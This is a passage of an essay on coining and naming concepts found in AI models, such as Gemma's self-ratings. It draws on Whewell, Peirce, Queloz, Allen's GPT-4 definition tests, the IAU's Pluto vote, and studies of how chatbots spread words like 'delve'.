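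If *good*_M meant "rated 4 or higher", it would apply to nearly everything Gemma writes, because Gemma gives most answers a 4 out of 5. A comparative definition, such as "rated higher than most of Gemma's other answers to the same question", would be much more informative. It would also be closer to the training examples, which paired Gemma's highest-rated answer to a question with its lowest-rated one.

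The second norm, closeness, depends on the learner, so the same term can meet it for some people and not for others. The researchers who taught AlphaZero's concepts to people chose champions because they were the most likely to be able to learn them. The audience for a term about a publicly used model is not selected in this way.

Hewitt and colleagues would count a new word as a success if people can communicate something useful with it. Suppose Gemma's standard for a good answer differed from ours only in favouring longer answers. A user could then ask for short *good*_M answers and easily check whether they were both good and short. This is a sensible test of whether a word helps people control a model, but it doesn't test whether the word helps them understand the model, because a user could pass it without being able to recognise a *good*_M answer.

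### Why should anyone adopt it?

A term can be exact, fruitful and well formed and still give most people no reason to use it. In *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, Queloz (2022) asks why people should let a new concept guide their thoughts and actions, and calls this the authority problem. Logicians may accept a concept because it is more precise or consistent than the old one, but other people usually want something else from a concept. Queloz borrows a comparison from Wittgenstein, in which someone who asks for a bread knife won't be grateful for a razor blade just because it is sharper.

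Philosophers have tried to replace the vague everyday concept of a person with a precise one. If the precise concept permitted killing infants in situations where our ordinary concept suggests this would be abhorrent, its precision would not be a good enough reason to act on it.

Queloz also discusses Ronald Dworkin's proposal to define liberty so that it could never conflict with equality. Bernard Williams objected that people value liberty because they don't want to be in somebody else's power, and a new definition doesn't change that. When a just law restricts what some citizens can do, they have still lost something, and a concept of liberty that denies the loss serves them badly. On this view, our concepts of liberty and equality should conflict because the things we care about conflict.

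Queloz concludes that a concept gets its authority from people's present concerns, meaning the needs, interests and aims they would still endorse on reflection. Someone who proposes a concept should be able to offer its intended users an argument of this form:

1. You have concern *C*.
2. You can satisfy *C* better if you use concept *X* than if you try to do so without it.
3. Therefore you have some reason to use *X*.

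Other concerns can outweigh this reason to use a concept, and people with different concerns may have reason to use different ones. The approach suits coined terms because it doesn't depend on a concept's history. On a rival theory, a concept's function is the past effects that explain why people kept using it, but a new concept has no such effects.

*Good*_M is useful to a developer who has Gemma choose among its own answers, because she needs to know which answers it will favour. A patient who asks Gemma about a symptom wants to know whether the answer is right. It would help her to know that a high rating from Gemma doesn't show that an answer is correct, but she can learn that from one plain sentence, so the case for teaching her a new word is weak.

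The distinction between engaged and disengaged use, which Queloz takes from the philosopher Adrian Moore, is especially helpful for evaluative model concepts. Someone who understands what the Sabbath is and what it requires of believers, but doesn't observe it, uses the concept in the disengaged way, while a believer uses it in the engaged way. People may have good reason to use *good*_M in the disengaged way, to predict Gemma's ratings, but they have much less reason to use it in the engaged way, by treating a high rating as a reason to prefer an answer. A name that contains the word "good" encourages the engaged use.

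### Transparent names and neutral ones

A name can help readers guess the meaning or keep them from guessing wrongly, but doing both is hard. Whewell reports a dispute about Luke Howard's names for clouds. An encyclopaedia offered English equivalents, including "curl-cloud" for "cirrus". Howard rejected them, pointing out that cirrus clouds can be straight as well as curled. He argued that an English name conveys only part of the definition, and an observer needs all of it. He also wanted names that people in every country could use without translation.

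Whewell adds that departing from a word's ordinary meaning is worse the more familiar the word is. English speakers can accept a straight cirrus, but a straight curl-cloud sounds like a mistake.

ISO 704, the international standard for terminology work, recommends qualities on both sides of this dispute. A term should be *transparent*, so that people can work out at least part of the concept from its form, and *appropriate*, which includes avoiding misleading connotations. The standard's other principles are consistency with related terms, brevity, ease of forming derived words, linguistic correctness and a preference for the native language. "Curl-cloud" is transparent and native but misleading. People who don't know Latin can't work out what "cirrus" means from its form, though its connotations are neutral.

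Whewell and Peirce disagree about when to coin a new word rather than adapt an old one. Whewell prefers to adapt an old word if people can keep most of its ordinary meaning, fix the rest exactly and avoid ambiguity. Otherwise he recommends a new one. For example, "physician" could no longer mean a person who studies physics, so he proposed "physicist". Peirce wanted technical terms in philosophy to be so outlandish that careless thinkers would not borrow them. He thought that a reader who doesn't know what a word means is much better off knowing that he doesn't. In 1905, after others had used his word "pragmatism" in ways he disliked, he renamed his own view "pragmaticism", hoping the new word was ugly enough that nobody would take it.

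Whewell worried mainly about readers who won't bother to learn a new word, and Peirce about readers who think they already know it. Whewell also recognised Peirce's danger, and complained that popular writers misuse "force" and "momentum" because these are also everyday words. For AI, Peirce's worry seems more serious when a term expresses approval, because few people will ask what "good" means, while someone who has never heard of "brell" will at least ask about it.

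Whewell suggests choosing a word according to its purpose. Names for kinds of things can be arbitrary. "Parnassia" would still be a good name for a plant if it turned out not to grow on Mount Parnassus. Numbers make bad names, though, because a new species found between numbers 1 and 2 would upset the series. Words that describe things should have a meaningful origin. Michael Faraday, for example, named the two ends of a current's path through a solution "anode" and "cathode", from Greek words for a way up and a way down. Whewell doubts that arbitrary words such as "alphode" and "betode" would have caught on.

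By this standard, "brell" is a reasonable name for a unit researchers have found in a network. It is certainly better than a number from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, which another training run would assign to something else. *Good*_M is different because people use it to describe answers, so Whewell would want its name to be informative.

### Testing a definition with a language model

A coiner can test a definition before publishing it by checking whether someone else can apply it. Allen (2023), in *Conceptual engineering using large language models*, gave this task to GPT-4. In the first prompt of each test, Allen supplied a concept's name, its definition and a short description of one item, and asked GPT-4 to argue, using only the definition, that the item fell under the concept. In the second, Allen included this argument and asked for a final answer of "positive" or "negative",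 with "negative" as the answer if there was too little information.

In *Carnap's Robot Redux*, Allen describes a 1955 thought experiment by Carnap in which an investigator gives a robot a definition and a description of an individual, then asks whether the definition applies. The definition serves as a classification procedure in Nado's sense, a shareable method for sorting things.

Allen tested three definitions each of PLANET and WOMAN. The items came from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit, and the descriptions from Wikipedia. For PLANET, Allen sampled 50 objects that Wikidata lists as planets and 50 other bodies too small to be stars. For WOMAN, the sample contained 50 people whom Wikidata lists as female or as trans women and 50 whom it lists as male, non-binary or trans men. The last column below shows Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

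κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Here *a* is the share of items on which GPT-4 and Wikidata agreed, and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance. With two equal groups, *c* is about 0.5, so 98% agreement gives a kappa of 0.96.

| Concept | Source of the definition | Wrongly rejected | Wrongly accepted | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLANET | *Oxford English Dictionary* | 1 | 3 | 0.92 |
| PLANET | Astronomers' draft, 16 August 2006 | 1 | 2 | 0.94 |
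| PLANET | Astronomers' final version, 24 August 2006 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| WOMAN | *Oxford English Dictionary* | 2 | 2 | 0.92 |
| WOMAN | Haslanger | 2 | 1 | 0.94 |
| WOMAN | Homosaurus, a vocabulary of LGBTQ+ terms | 0 | 2 | 0.96 |

Allen takes the high scores as evidence that GPT-4 can apply such definitions usefully. But the best score for PLANET suggests that GPT-4 relied on what it already knew about the word "planet". The final definition, which the International Astronomical Union adopted, covers only bodies that orbit the Sun and have cleared the neighbourhood around their orbits. Only eight known bodies meet it, so at least 42 of the 50 "planets" in the sample did not, yet GPT-4 rejected only one. The prompt told GPT-4 to use only the definition, but Allen acknowledges not having tested the effect of that instruction.

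The results for WOMAN have a similar weakness. Haslanger's definition depends on bodily features and social subordination, which a short Wikipedia summary rarely mentions. GPT-4 should therefore often have answered "negative", but it accepted 48 of the 50 women. It rejected one of the other two, a former governor of the Austrian state of Styria, on the grounds that her summary mentioned neither her bodily features nor any subordination. Allen counts this as a mistake, partly because the argument got a clause of the definition wrong, but the prompt's instructions were to answer "negative" when information was missing.

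Haslanger's definition and the dictionary's differ greatly in meaning, yet their scores differ by only 0.02. The experiment therefore doesn't show which definition GPT-4 was applying, or whether it was applying either. It would have helped to repeat the test without a definition, and to repeat it with a made-up word in place of "planet" or "woman".

The written arguments were more informative than the scores. Allen reviewed all 18 errors and attributed 12 to Wikidata. For instance, Wikidata listed a brown dwarf, an object between a planet and a star in mass, as a planet, and GPT-4 correctly classified it as a non-planet. Allen was the only reviewer, however, and some of these judgments are debatable. In one case, GPT-4 classified an author as a woman based on the pronouns "she/they", and Allen agreed. All six tests also used the same proprietary model, though Allen says later work applied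 the approach successfully with seven models.

### Could this test a definition of a model concept?

The method's main weakness would matter less for a coined term. GPT-4 had already learned the word "planet" in training, but no model has learned what a newly coined word means. If a model classifies items correctly using the new word, the definition must have helped, unless the items themselves reveal the answer.

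Wikidata has no list of *good*_M answers, so the correct classifications would have to come from Gemma. A suitable test could work like this:

1. Collect new questions, have Gemma write several answers to each, and average its ratings of each answer over repeated runs.
2. Give a different model a proposed definition of *good*_M under a meaningless name. Show it pairs of answers and ask which fits the definition better.
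3. Repeat the test with the same pairs, but replace the definition with the question "Which answer is better?"
4. Compare both sets of choices with Gemma's ratings.

If the second model agreed with Gemma on 85% of pairs using the definition and on 84% using only the word "better", the definition would add almost nothing. If the figures were 85% and 60%, the definition would capture something distinctive about Gemma's standard. The original experiment lacked this comparison with ordinary English.

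The second model in this test should come from another company, since Google's Gemma and Gemini may share habits that no definition mentions. People should take the test too, because a definition that works for a model may not work for them. The most useful result of Allen's study was that it exposed mistakes in the reference data. This test could not do that, because as long as *good*_M means "what Gemma rates highly", Gemma's average ratings are correct by definition.

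If nobody can define a concept, the second model could receive labelled examples instead. A good result would show that the examples are enough to classify new cases like those in the test. This is less than a definition provides, but it is often all a coiner has.

### Three names for one concept

Suppose researchers have defined an answer as *good*_M if Gemma rates it higher than most of its other answers to the same question. They could keep the marked word, use a descriptive compound such as "Gemma-favoured", or invent a string such as "tovic". The table shows how well each name meets each norm.

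| Norm | *good*_M | Gemma-favoured | tovic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer old words (Whewell) | Yes, with a mark | Yes | No |
| Single exact meaning (Peirce, Carnap) | Weak, because the mark is lost in speech | Fairly strong, though "favoured" doesn't mention ratings | Strong if readers know the definition |
| Safe from careless borrowing (Peirce) | No | Partly | Yes, while it is unfamiliar |
| No unproved theory in the name (Whewell) | Suggests that Gemma tracks a kind of goodness | Suggests only that Gemma prefers the answer | Suggests nothing |
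| Similarity (Carnap) | Suggests a closeness to "good" that nobody has shown | Points to Gemma's ratings | Points to nothing |
| Transparency (ISO 704) | Partial and misleading | High | None |
| Appropriateness (ISO 704) | Poor, because it expresses approval | Good | Good |
| Brevity (ISO 704) | Good | Fair | Good |
| Derived words (Whewell, ISO 704) | Awkward: "*goodness*_M" | Awkward: "Gemma-favouredness" | Easy: "tovicity" |
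| Closeness to learners (Hewitt and colleagues) | Seems close, but readers may learn the wrong concept | Close for anyone who knows what Gemma is | Distant until readers have seen examples |
| Fruitfulness, simplicity, level of abstraction, authority | Depends on the definition | Depends on the definition | Depends on the definition |

The norms in the last row matter most, and choosing a name can't satisfy them. The three names share a definition, so they are equally useful for stating truths about Gemma. They differ in what readers will assume before looking up the definition.

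"Gemma-favoured" is the best of the three for now because it describes what researchers have measured without implying why Gemma prefers some answers. Its disadvantage is that it refers to one model, whereas a lasting term should apply to a pattern wherever it occurs. But nobody has shown that the pattern in Gemma's ratings occurs elsewhere, so a more general name would be premature, like "leucocyclite". If researchers later find it in other models, they will need another name, because a "Gemma-favoured" answer that Gemma had never rated would be as awkward as a straight curl-cloud. "Tovic" would then be a reasonable candidate, although Whewell would still prefer a name that describes the pattern.

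*Good*_M does worst on the norms that concern misunderstanding, though this matters less in a research paper.

### What an entry for the term should record

Other researchers can't apply any of these terms from the name alone, so they need a public entry they can check. The draft entry below uses a proposed format derived from the norms. Its facts come from the experiment on *good*_M, but its test of application is new.

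| Field | Draft entry |
|---|---|
| Term | Gemma-favoured (adjective, used of answers). Earlier name: *good*_M. |
| Status | Provisional. Applies to one model. |
| Model and version | Gemma, two billion parameters. Add the exact release, the settings and the full wording of the rating prompt. |
| Definition | An answer is Gemma-favoured if this model rates it higher than most of its other answers to the same question. |
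| Purpose | Helps developers predict which answers the model will select when it judges its own work. A high rating is not a reason to believe an answer. |
| Nearest existing words | "Good", "agreeable". Add the results of a test against each. |
| Clear examples | Add at least 20 pairs of answers with their ratings, including refusals, which often get the lowest scores. |
| Near misses | Add answers that people would expect to pass but that narrowly fail, with their ratings. |
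| Test of application | Sample seven answers to a new question. Have the model rate each one 20 times from 1 to 5, and average the ratings. An answer passes if its average is above the median of the seven. |
| Results so far | When asked for "extremely *good*_M" answers, the model produced answers that it rated 3.8 on average. For "extremely not *good*_M", the average was 3.2. |
| Known failures | The model gives most answers a 4, so many averages may be nearly equal. Nobody has compared the term with the plain word "good" or tested it on another model. |
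| Changes | Date, author and reason for each change to the definition, with the old wording. |

The purpose field states why anyone should use the term, which is Queloz's question, and its warning discourages engaged use. The record of changes applies Haack's distinction by showing readers whether a new definition adds a discovery or only reflects a different use.

The numbers in the test are only a starting point. With seven answers, at most three can be above the median, so the term can never apply to everything the model writes. Twenty ratings may be too few if the model's scores vary a lot, and a difference of a few hundredths of a point shouldn't count. Researchers could repeat the whole procedure, measure how much the average for a single answer changes, and use that to set a minimum difference.

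When Google releases a new version of Gemma, researchers should rerun the test on the stored answers before applying the entry to it. If the new version ranks the answers differently, they should start a separate entry and keep the old one, because papers about the earlier model will still use the term in its original sense.

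## Who should have authority over the vocabulary?

A public entry for a term such as "Gemma-favoured" needs an editor, who decides whether a new definition replaces the old one or starts a separate entry. This gives the editor a little power over how others talk about the model. The editor would have much more power if the term were "honest" and regulators relied on the entry, or if a chatbot taught the word to its users. Most philosophers who write about the implementation problem see the lack of control over words as an obstacle. Queloz and Bieber argue in *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation* (2021) that a free society has good reasons to keep that obstacle in place.

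### Control through institutions

Institutions can control which concepts people use, whether or not anyone can control what words mean. Queloz and Bieber's main example is the World Health Organization (WHO), which publishes and regularly revises the International Classification of Diseases. Doctors, insurers, drug companies, regulators and lawyers all work with the classification, so they can adopt a new concept at the same time. Legal systems have similar control. Central authorities in each jurisdiction settle which concepts lawyers should use, and lawyers learn these concepts and the rules for changing them in their training.

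A society could in principle extend such control to every area of life. Queloz and Bieber imagine a powerful Ministry of Conceptual Engineering that does this. They think it could largely solve the implementation problem, so how much control anyone has over concepts is partly a political choice. But they give two arguments against creating one.

The liberal argument draws on the political theorist Judith Shklar, who held that politics should aim first to protect the weak from the cruelty of the powerful. On this view, people should give an institution only as much power as they would risk seeing in the wrong hands. The ministry might begin by removing oppressive concepts, but later officials could use the same powers to introduce them. The argument also applies to companies, because Shklar distinguished the powerful from the weak, not the state from everyone else.

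The democratic argument is about consent. Citizens use a concept of legitimacy to judge whether their government has a right to rule. If the government could choose that concept, it could pick one it was certain to satisfy, and the citizens' consent would no longer limit its power. Letting voters decide the ministry's policy would not solve this, because the ministry's work would affect how they thought about the next vote.

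Queloz and Bieber argue that a well-designed concept can leave only one reasonable answer about what it applies to, even if people are free to decide for themselves. If a government got everyone to use "legitimate" to mean "appointed under the current constitution", anyone who knew it had been appointed that way would have to call it legitimate, whatever it had done since.

Another objection is that a society's existing concepts may already be oppressive, and making concepts hard to change protects the oppressive ones. Queloz and Bieber answer that the people who benefit from oppressive concepts tend to be powerful already and would probably take over any institution that controlled concepts. This is plausible, but it means that people harmed by a concept may have to wait a long time while others are persuaded.

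Queloz and Bieber do not treat either argument as decisive in every case. Less control carries less risk, and the need for coordination can justify some control in medicine and law. They propose three checks for such cases: the authority should be limited to one domain, it should announce that it is changing a concept, and the people in charge should be answerable to others, for instance through elections. Elsewhere, people may recommend concepts but should not have the power to enforce them.

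Nimtz replied in 2024 that this overstates the danger, because Queloz and Bieber consider only enforcement from above. His own method, establishing a social norm through persuasion, does not need a government ministry to enforce it. He accepts that campaigns from below can be coercive too, since a group could declare itself the authority on a word and threaten to humiliate anyone who used it differently. The risk therefore depends on the procedure used.

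Nimtz is right that the arguments against a ministry do not rule out every way of spreading a concept. But his disagreement with Queloz and Bieber is smaller than it looks, since they also want conceptual change to depend on persuasion.

Repetition is harder to judge, because it can change a concept without force or argument. Queloz and Bieber cite Victor Klemperer, who recorded how the Nazis used language. Klemperer noticed that young Germans still associated heroism with military bravery after the regime had fallen. Nobody had needed to define heroism for them, because newspapers, broadcasts and schoolbooks had used soldiers as the examples of heroes for 12 years.

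### Experts and opponents

Relying on experts seems to be a gentler way to control what words mean. Some externalists believe that experts' usage determines what a word means for everyone. If so, a conceptual engineer only has to persuade the experts. Bartoli (2025) argues in *Social externalism and the implementation challenge* that this approach faces serious obstacles when a word is socially or politically significant.

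The obstacles to changing a word's meaning depend on whose usage determines that meaning. On one view, which Bartoli calls Power Metasemantics, it is roughly the usage of people who actually have authority. Inequality affects who gets authority and whom others believe, so marginalised groups would find it very hard, though not impossible, to change a meaning. On the rival and seemingly fairer view, Virtue Metasemantics, it is roughly the usage of people who deserve to be followed. Bartoli finds problems with this view that may support Cappelen's pessimism about controlling meaning. One difficulty is that people who disagree about what "racism" should mean will often disagree about who understands racism best.

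A technical term for a unit in a network largely avoids this difficulty, since the people who study the network are the obvious experts. The difficulty remains for "honest", because knowing more than anyone about the pattern that a company calls honesty in its model does not make an engineer an authority on what honesty is.

People may also have good reasons to resist a concept even when they agree on all the facts. *Rational Conceptual Conflict and the Implementation Problem* (Gibbons, 2022) describes a Mississippi law that reserved words like "burger" and "hot dog" for products made from livestock. Its supporters said it would prevent confusion among shoppers, while makers of plant-based food said it was meant to protect farmers from competition. Each side stood to gain or lose money from the definition, so neither was likely to give way to an argument about which concept was clearer.

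Some people gain from the dispute itself. In another of Gibbons's examples, Jack calls himself a socialist and explains that he wants policies like those in Scandinavia. Jill agrees with him about what those policies are, but she insists that real socialism requires central planning, because saying so wins her political allies' approval. She gets that approval even if nobody changes how they use the word. Gibbons concludes that conceptual engineers should try to change the rewards for such behaviour as well as offer better arguments. He also warns that resistance is likely to be greatest for the most important concepts, because people's values and interests depend on them.

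Similar conflicts could arise over words for AI. Suppose a model often declines to answer medical questions. Its developer might call this "caution" and a competitor might call it "evasiveness", even though both measured the same refusal rate. Requiring companies to publish the test results behind such words would make flattering names less useful to them.

### The vote on "planet"

The best-known attempt to settle a word's meaning by vote took place in Prague on 24 August 2006, when members of the International Astronomical Union (IAU) defined "planet". According to National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026), astronomers had by then discovered that Pluto was one of thousands of icy bodies beyond Neptune. In 2005 they found another, later named Eris, which was slightly smaller than Pluto but about 25% more massive. It was hard to justify counting Pluto but not Eris as a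 planet, and many more bodies like them might exist.

A draft definition, which the IAU (2006) announced on 16 August, would have given the Solar System 12 planets. These were the eight that are planets today, the asteroid Ceres, and three "plutons", a new category that included Pluto. Eight days later, the members adopted a different definition. It says that a planet is a celestial body that:

1. orbits the Sun;
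2. has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round; and
3. has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

Pluto fails the third condition. The members put it in a new class of "dwarf planets", which meet the first two conditions but not the third, and are not moons. Despite the name, a dwarf planet is not a kind of planet under this definition. A rival resolution would have made it one by calling the other eight planets "classical planets", but it received only 91 votes.

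The IAU (2006) reported that more than 2,500 astronomers took part in the assembly. Only about 400 were present to vote. Nobody counted the votes on the main definition, because the majority was so large. The members voted 237 to 157, with 17 abstentions, to make Pluto the prototype of a new category of objects. They then rejected a coined name for the category, "plutonian objects", by 186 votes to 183.

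The IAU presented the definition as being for its own use, but "planet" was also an everyday word. National Geographic reports a public outcry, including angry letters to planetariums from seven-year-olds. The astrophysicist Alice Zurlo, a student at the time, accepts the result but says Pluto will always be a planet to her.

Scientists had more serious objections. The definition mentions the Sun, so it leaves out the roughly 6,000 known worlds that orbit other stars. In 2018 the IAU adopted a separate working definition for these. They must orbit a star, a brown dwarf or the remains of a star, and must have cleared their orbits. If *m* is the object's mass, *M* the mass of the body it orbits and *M*_J the mass of Jupiter, they must also satisfy

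*m* < 13*M*_J and *m*/*M* ≤ 1/25

Some astronomers find the limit of 13 Jupiter masses too rigid. Others object to the requirement in both definitions that a planet clear its orbit, because asteroids move along or near the orbits of Earth and Jupiter. Planets that have escaped from their stars don't meet either definition.

Twenty years later, astronomers still refer to the IAU's definition, though Kevin Hoy, an astronomy doctoral student, doubts that anyone is a big fan of it. Many geoscientists instead use definitions based on a body's physical properties. The drawback is that if being round and geologically interesting is enough, there may be more than 100 additional planets, including the Moon, as Pearson (2026) explains in *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn’t*.

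The dispute has also returned to politics. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, raised it before a US Senate committee on 28 April 2026 and declared himself "very much in the camp of 'Make Pluto a Planet Again'" (Wong, 2026, *Pluto isn’t a planet for the same reason whales aren’t fish*). A German news report, n-tv's *Nasa-Chef entfacht Streit um Planetenstatus von Pluto neu* (2026), gives national pride as the main motive, since Pluto was the only planet an American had discovered. Brown (2026), in *Mike Brown is very sorry, but Pluto still isn’t a planet*, replies that restoring Pluto's status would owe more to nostalgia than to science.

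The vote gave astronomers a common reference point, but it did not settle how everyone, or even every scientist, should use the word. The small number of voters made the decision easier to attack, but a larger vote would probably not have satisfied people who saw no reason to let astronomers decide for them.

Official names for genes and diseases have usually caused less trouble. In 2020 the committee that approves human gene names changed symbols such as MARCH1 because spreadsheet programs kept turning them into dates. In 2022 the WHO began to replace "monkeypox" with "mpox", after complaints that people were using the old name in racist ways, and allowed both names for a year. Both changes solved a problem that users could recognise, without changing what the name applied to. The vote on "planet" kept the name but removed Pluto from the category, a change that people were much more likely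 to notice and dislike.

### Do chatbots change the words people use?

Queloz and Bieber's ministry would need schools, officials and some means of enforcement. A company with a popular chatbot may be able to spread words without them. The best evidence comes from words such as "delve" and "meticulous", which ChatGPT used far more than people did, though no company seems to have promoted them on purpose. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews evidence that this habit came from training on human feedback.

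Such words soon became more common in writing. The same review cites an estimate that authors used a language model on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. But this is weak evidence that the authors' own vocabulary changed, because a model can put a word into a text without the author adopting it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) measured how much revision changed the words in essays, where zero means that both drafts used the same words equally often. When people revised their own essays, the change was typically 0.2 to 0.3. When GPT-5-mini revised the essays, the change was nearly three times as large.

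Unscripted speech is better evidence because speakers choose the words themselves. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT uses especially often, and later extended their data to April 2026. They trained a classifier to recognise spontaneous speech from the audio, which left 824,634 episodes totalling about 737,000 hours.

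To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they combined other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. If *y*_j(*t*) is the share of episodes in month *t* that contain word *j*, the estimate is

*ŷ*(*t*) = *w*₁*y*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*y*₂(*t*) + … + *w*ₙ*y*ₙ(*t*)

The weights *w* are not negative and add up to 1. The researchers chose them so that the estimate matched actual use of "delve" as closely as possible before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Any later difference between the two is evidence of ChatGPT's influence. The table shows how far the use of "delve" was above or below the estimate.

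| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

The early rise was clearest for science and technology (*p* = 0.01), where speakers had probably read the most text from ChatGPT. Words other than "delve" rose too. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them by a margin unlikely to be chance. The other eight became less common, two of them clearly.

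Use of "delve" declined after mid-2024. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid it once they heard it was a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's later models also used it much less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than expected.

A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), supports the general trend. It compared 22.1 million words from conversational podcasts recorded before and after 2022. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common and six less common, and the overall rise was statistically significant. Their synonyms showed no significant change. "Delve" rose by 47%, but this could have been chance, because it occurred only a few dozen times in each period. Anderson and colleagues are more cautious about the cause, and leave open whether AI caused the trend or the language was already changing.

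To test the cause directly, Yakura and colleagues also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms for certain things, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 players had noticed a pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

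A chatbot's influence in a single conversation may not be unusual. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied real conversations with ChatGPT in eight languages and found that people adapted their style to it about as much as they do to another person. But the scale is unusual, because one company can hold millions of conversations in which the same words keep coming up. In a simulated network of speakers, Yakura and colleagues found that a single source with many connections spread a word much further than an ordinary speaker did, even to people who had no direct contact with it.

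A company could therefore make a word more common, and most people might not notice. It is less clear that the company could teach them a new concept. Speakers already knew what the words in these studies meant, and the experiment only asked people to swap one familiar word for another. A coined term would need many informative examples, as "heroism" had in Klemperer's account. People might also resist it, as they did "delve", because they would quickly recognise it as a word from AI.

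### Who should name model concepts?

The laboratory that trained a model is an obvious candidate. Its staff can inspect the model's weights and training data and rerun old versions, and they often notice a pattern before anyone else. Peirce's rule that whoever introduces a concept should name it would often let them choose the name. But a company has a financial reason to choose flattering names, and users can't vote out the people who choose them. The company could also spread a name by training its chatbot to use it, without persuading anyone that the name was a good one.

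Outside researchers can compare models from several companies, which is necessary for any term meant to outlast one model. They also have less reason to protect a product. However, if a company doesn't give them access to a model's weights, they may have to work from its answers alone. They also have their own interests. Gibbons points out that academics can advance their careers by defending provocative proposals. Reporting a newly discovered alien concept makes a more exciting paper than reporting the error rate of a familiar one. Finally, one research group can't require another to use its definition.

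Standards bodies can provide a common definition, and already do for general AI vocabulary. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines terms such as "AI system". National standards organisations vote on such documents. The US standards agency NIST released a glossary in 2023 that often lists several published definitions of the same term. A single definition is better for a contract or an audit, where both sides have to mean the same thing, but a list is better for a model concept that researchers are still investigating, because it records their disagreement without settling it too early.

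The main drawback of formal standards is that they take years to write, and a company may have replaced the model by then. Companies can also send their own experts to the committees. The vote on "planet" shows that a proper procedure does not guarantee that people outside the profession will accept the result.

The wider public has the best claim to words it already uses, such as "honesty", because these words affect whether people trust a model. People have much less interest in the name researchers give a single unit in a network. They can't check what the unit does, and few would take part in a consultation about it. Whether two networks share a concept is a factual question, so a public vote couldn't settle it.

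No single candidate suits every decision, so dividing the authority seems best. The table shows one way to do this, using Queloz and Bieber's checks.

| Decision | Who should make it | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| What to call a pattern in one model | Whoever finds it, inside or outside the company | A public entry with tests that others can repeat |
| Whether two models share the concept | Researchers independent of both companies | Access to both models and published disagreements |
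| Which definition to use in contracts and audits | A standards body | Open comment, and a review when the model changes |
| Whether a product may be advertised as "honest" or "safe" | Regulators and courts | Evidence of what ordinary users take the word to mean |
| Whether a chatbot should introduce a coined term to its users | The company, provided it says so openly | A definition at first use and independent monitoring |

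This arrangement leaves people free to use any of these words differently in ordinary conversation. It restricts only official or commercial claims, where a misleading word can do the most harm.

Monitoring a chatbot's vocabulary is feasible even without access to the model's weights. Yakura and colleagues identified ChatGPT's favourite words by having it edit texts that people had written before its release. An auditor could do the same with each new version of a chatbot. If *p* is the share of the original texts that contain a word and *q* is the share after editing, the model's preference for the word is

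log[*q* / (1 − *q*)] − log[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

This score is zero if the model leaves the word as common as it was. If a word appeared in 1% of the originals and 5% of the edited texts, the score would be about 1.65, using natural logarithms. For a coined term, *p* would be zero and the formula would need a small correction, but any appearance of the term would be informative. The auditor would also have to test ordinary conversations, since a model might use a term when it gives advice but not when it edits.

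## Do coined terms keep their meaning in public use?

A coined term can have a careful definition and an active editor and still fall out of use. If it survives, it may stay among specialists or change meaning as it spreads to the public. "Iifym", which dieters used for "if it fits your macros", became popular on Reddit and then faded. Hardly anyone says "polysemantic" except people who study the insides of neural networks. "Hallucination" began as a technical term in AI research, and millions of people now use it for a chatbot's mistakes.

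### Which new words survive?

Stewart and Eisenstein (2018), in *Making "fetch" happen*, looked for early signs that a word would survive in 1.6 billion Reddit comments written between June 2013 and May 2016. They found 1,125 nonstandard words that became steadily more common, such as "tbh" for "to be honest", and 533 that rose and then declined. They then measured how widely each word had spread among people and among sentences.

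*Social dissemination* compares the number of people who used a word in a month, *U*, with the number *Û* we would expect if everyone were equally likely to use it:

*D* = log *U* − log *Û*, where *Û* = the sum over all users of (1 − exp(−*fm*))

Here *f* is the word's share of all the words on the site and *m* is the number of words the user wrote. Suppose a word makes up one in 10,000 words, and 1,000 people write 5,000 words each. About 393 people should use it at least once. If only 100 do, *D* is about −1.37, so the word probably belongs to a small group of users. Stewart and Eisenstein made the same calculation for discussion threads and for Reddit's topic communities.

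*Linguistic dissemination* is the logarithm of the number of different three-word sequences that contain a word, minus the value that is normal for a word of that frequency. "Yikes" scores low because people mostly put it at the beginning or end of a sentence, while "ish" scores high because it can modify almost anything.

Stewart and Eisenstein found that words used in more kinds of sentence grew faster and survived longer. Among the growing words, this variety, called linguistic dissemination, explained 1.29% of the variation in growth over two years, compared with 0.40%, 0.29% and 0.27% for spread among users, communities and threads. These effects are all small, and a word's starting frequency explained far more (21.4%). The results are still a reason to choose a form that fits into many sentences, as "tovic" and "tovicity" do. But Stewart and Eisenstein counted spellings, not meanings,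 so a word that survived under a new meaning would count as a success. Use in more kinds of sentence may even make a change of meaning more likely, because each new kind gives people another chance to reinterpret the word.

A technical term can also become more common while few people use it. *Niche as a determinant of word fate in online groups* (2010) compares slang with product words in internet discussion groups. One product word was "ssh", a method for logging in to another computer securely. The product words began with unusually few users for their frequency, which normally predicts decline, but they became much more common before many people used them. People adopted "ssh" partly because they were adopting the technology. The comparison covers only words that rose, so it can't show how often technical terms fail. It fits the view that demand would help a word like "brell" more than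 advertising would.

### Newton's "mass" and "weight"

Even a society with modern science may fail to keep a useful distinction. English speakers used "weight" for both the quantity of matter in a body and the force of gravity on it. In 1687 Isaac Newton separated the two, using "mass" for the quantity of matter.

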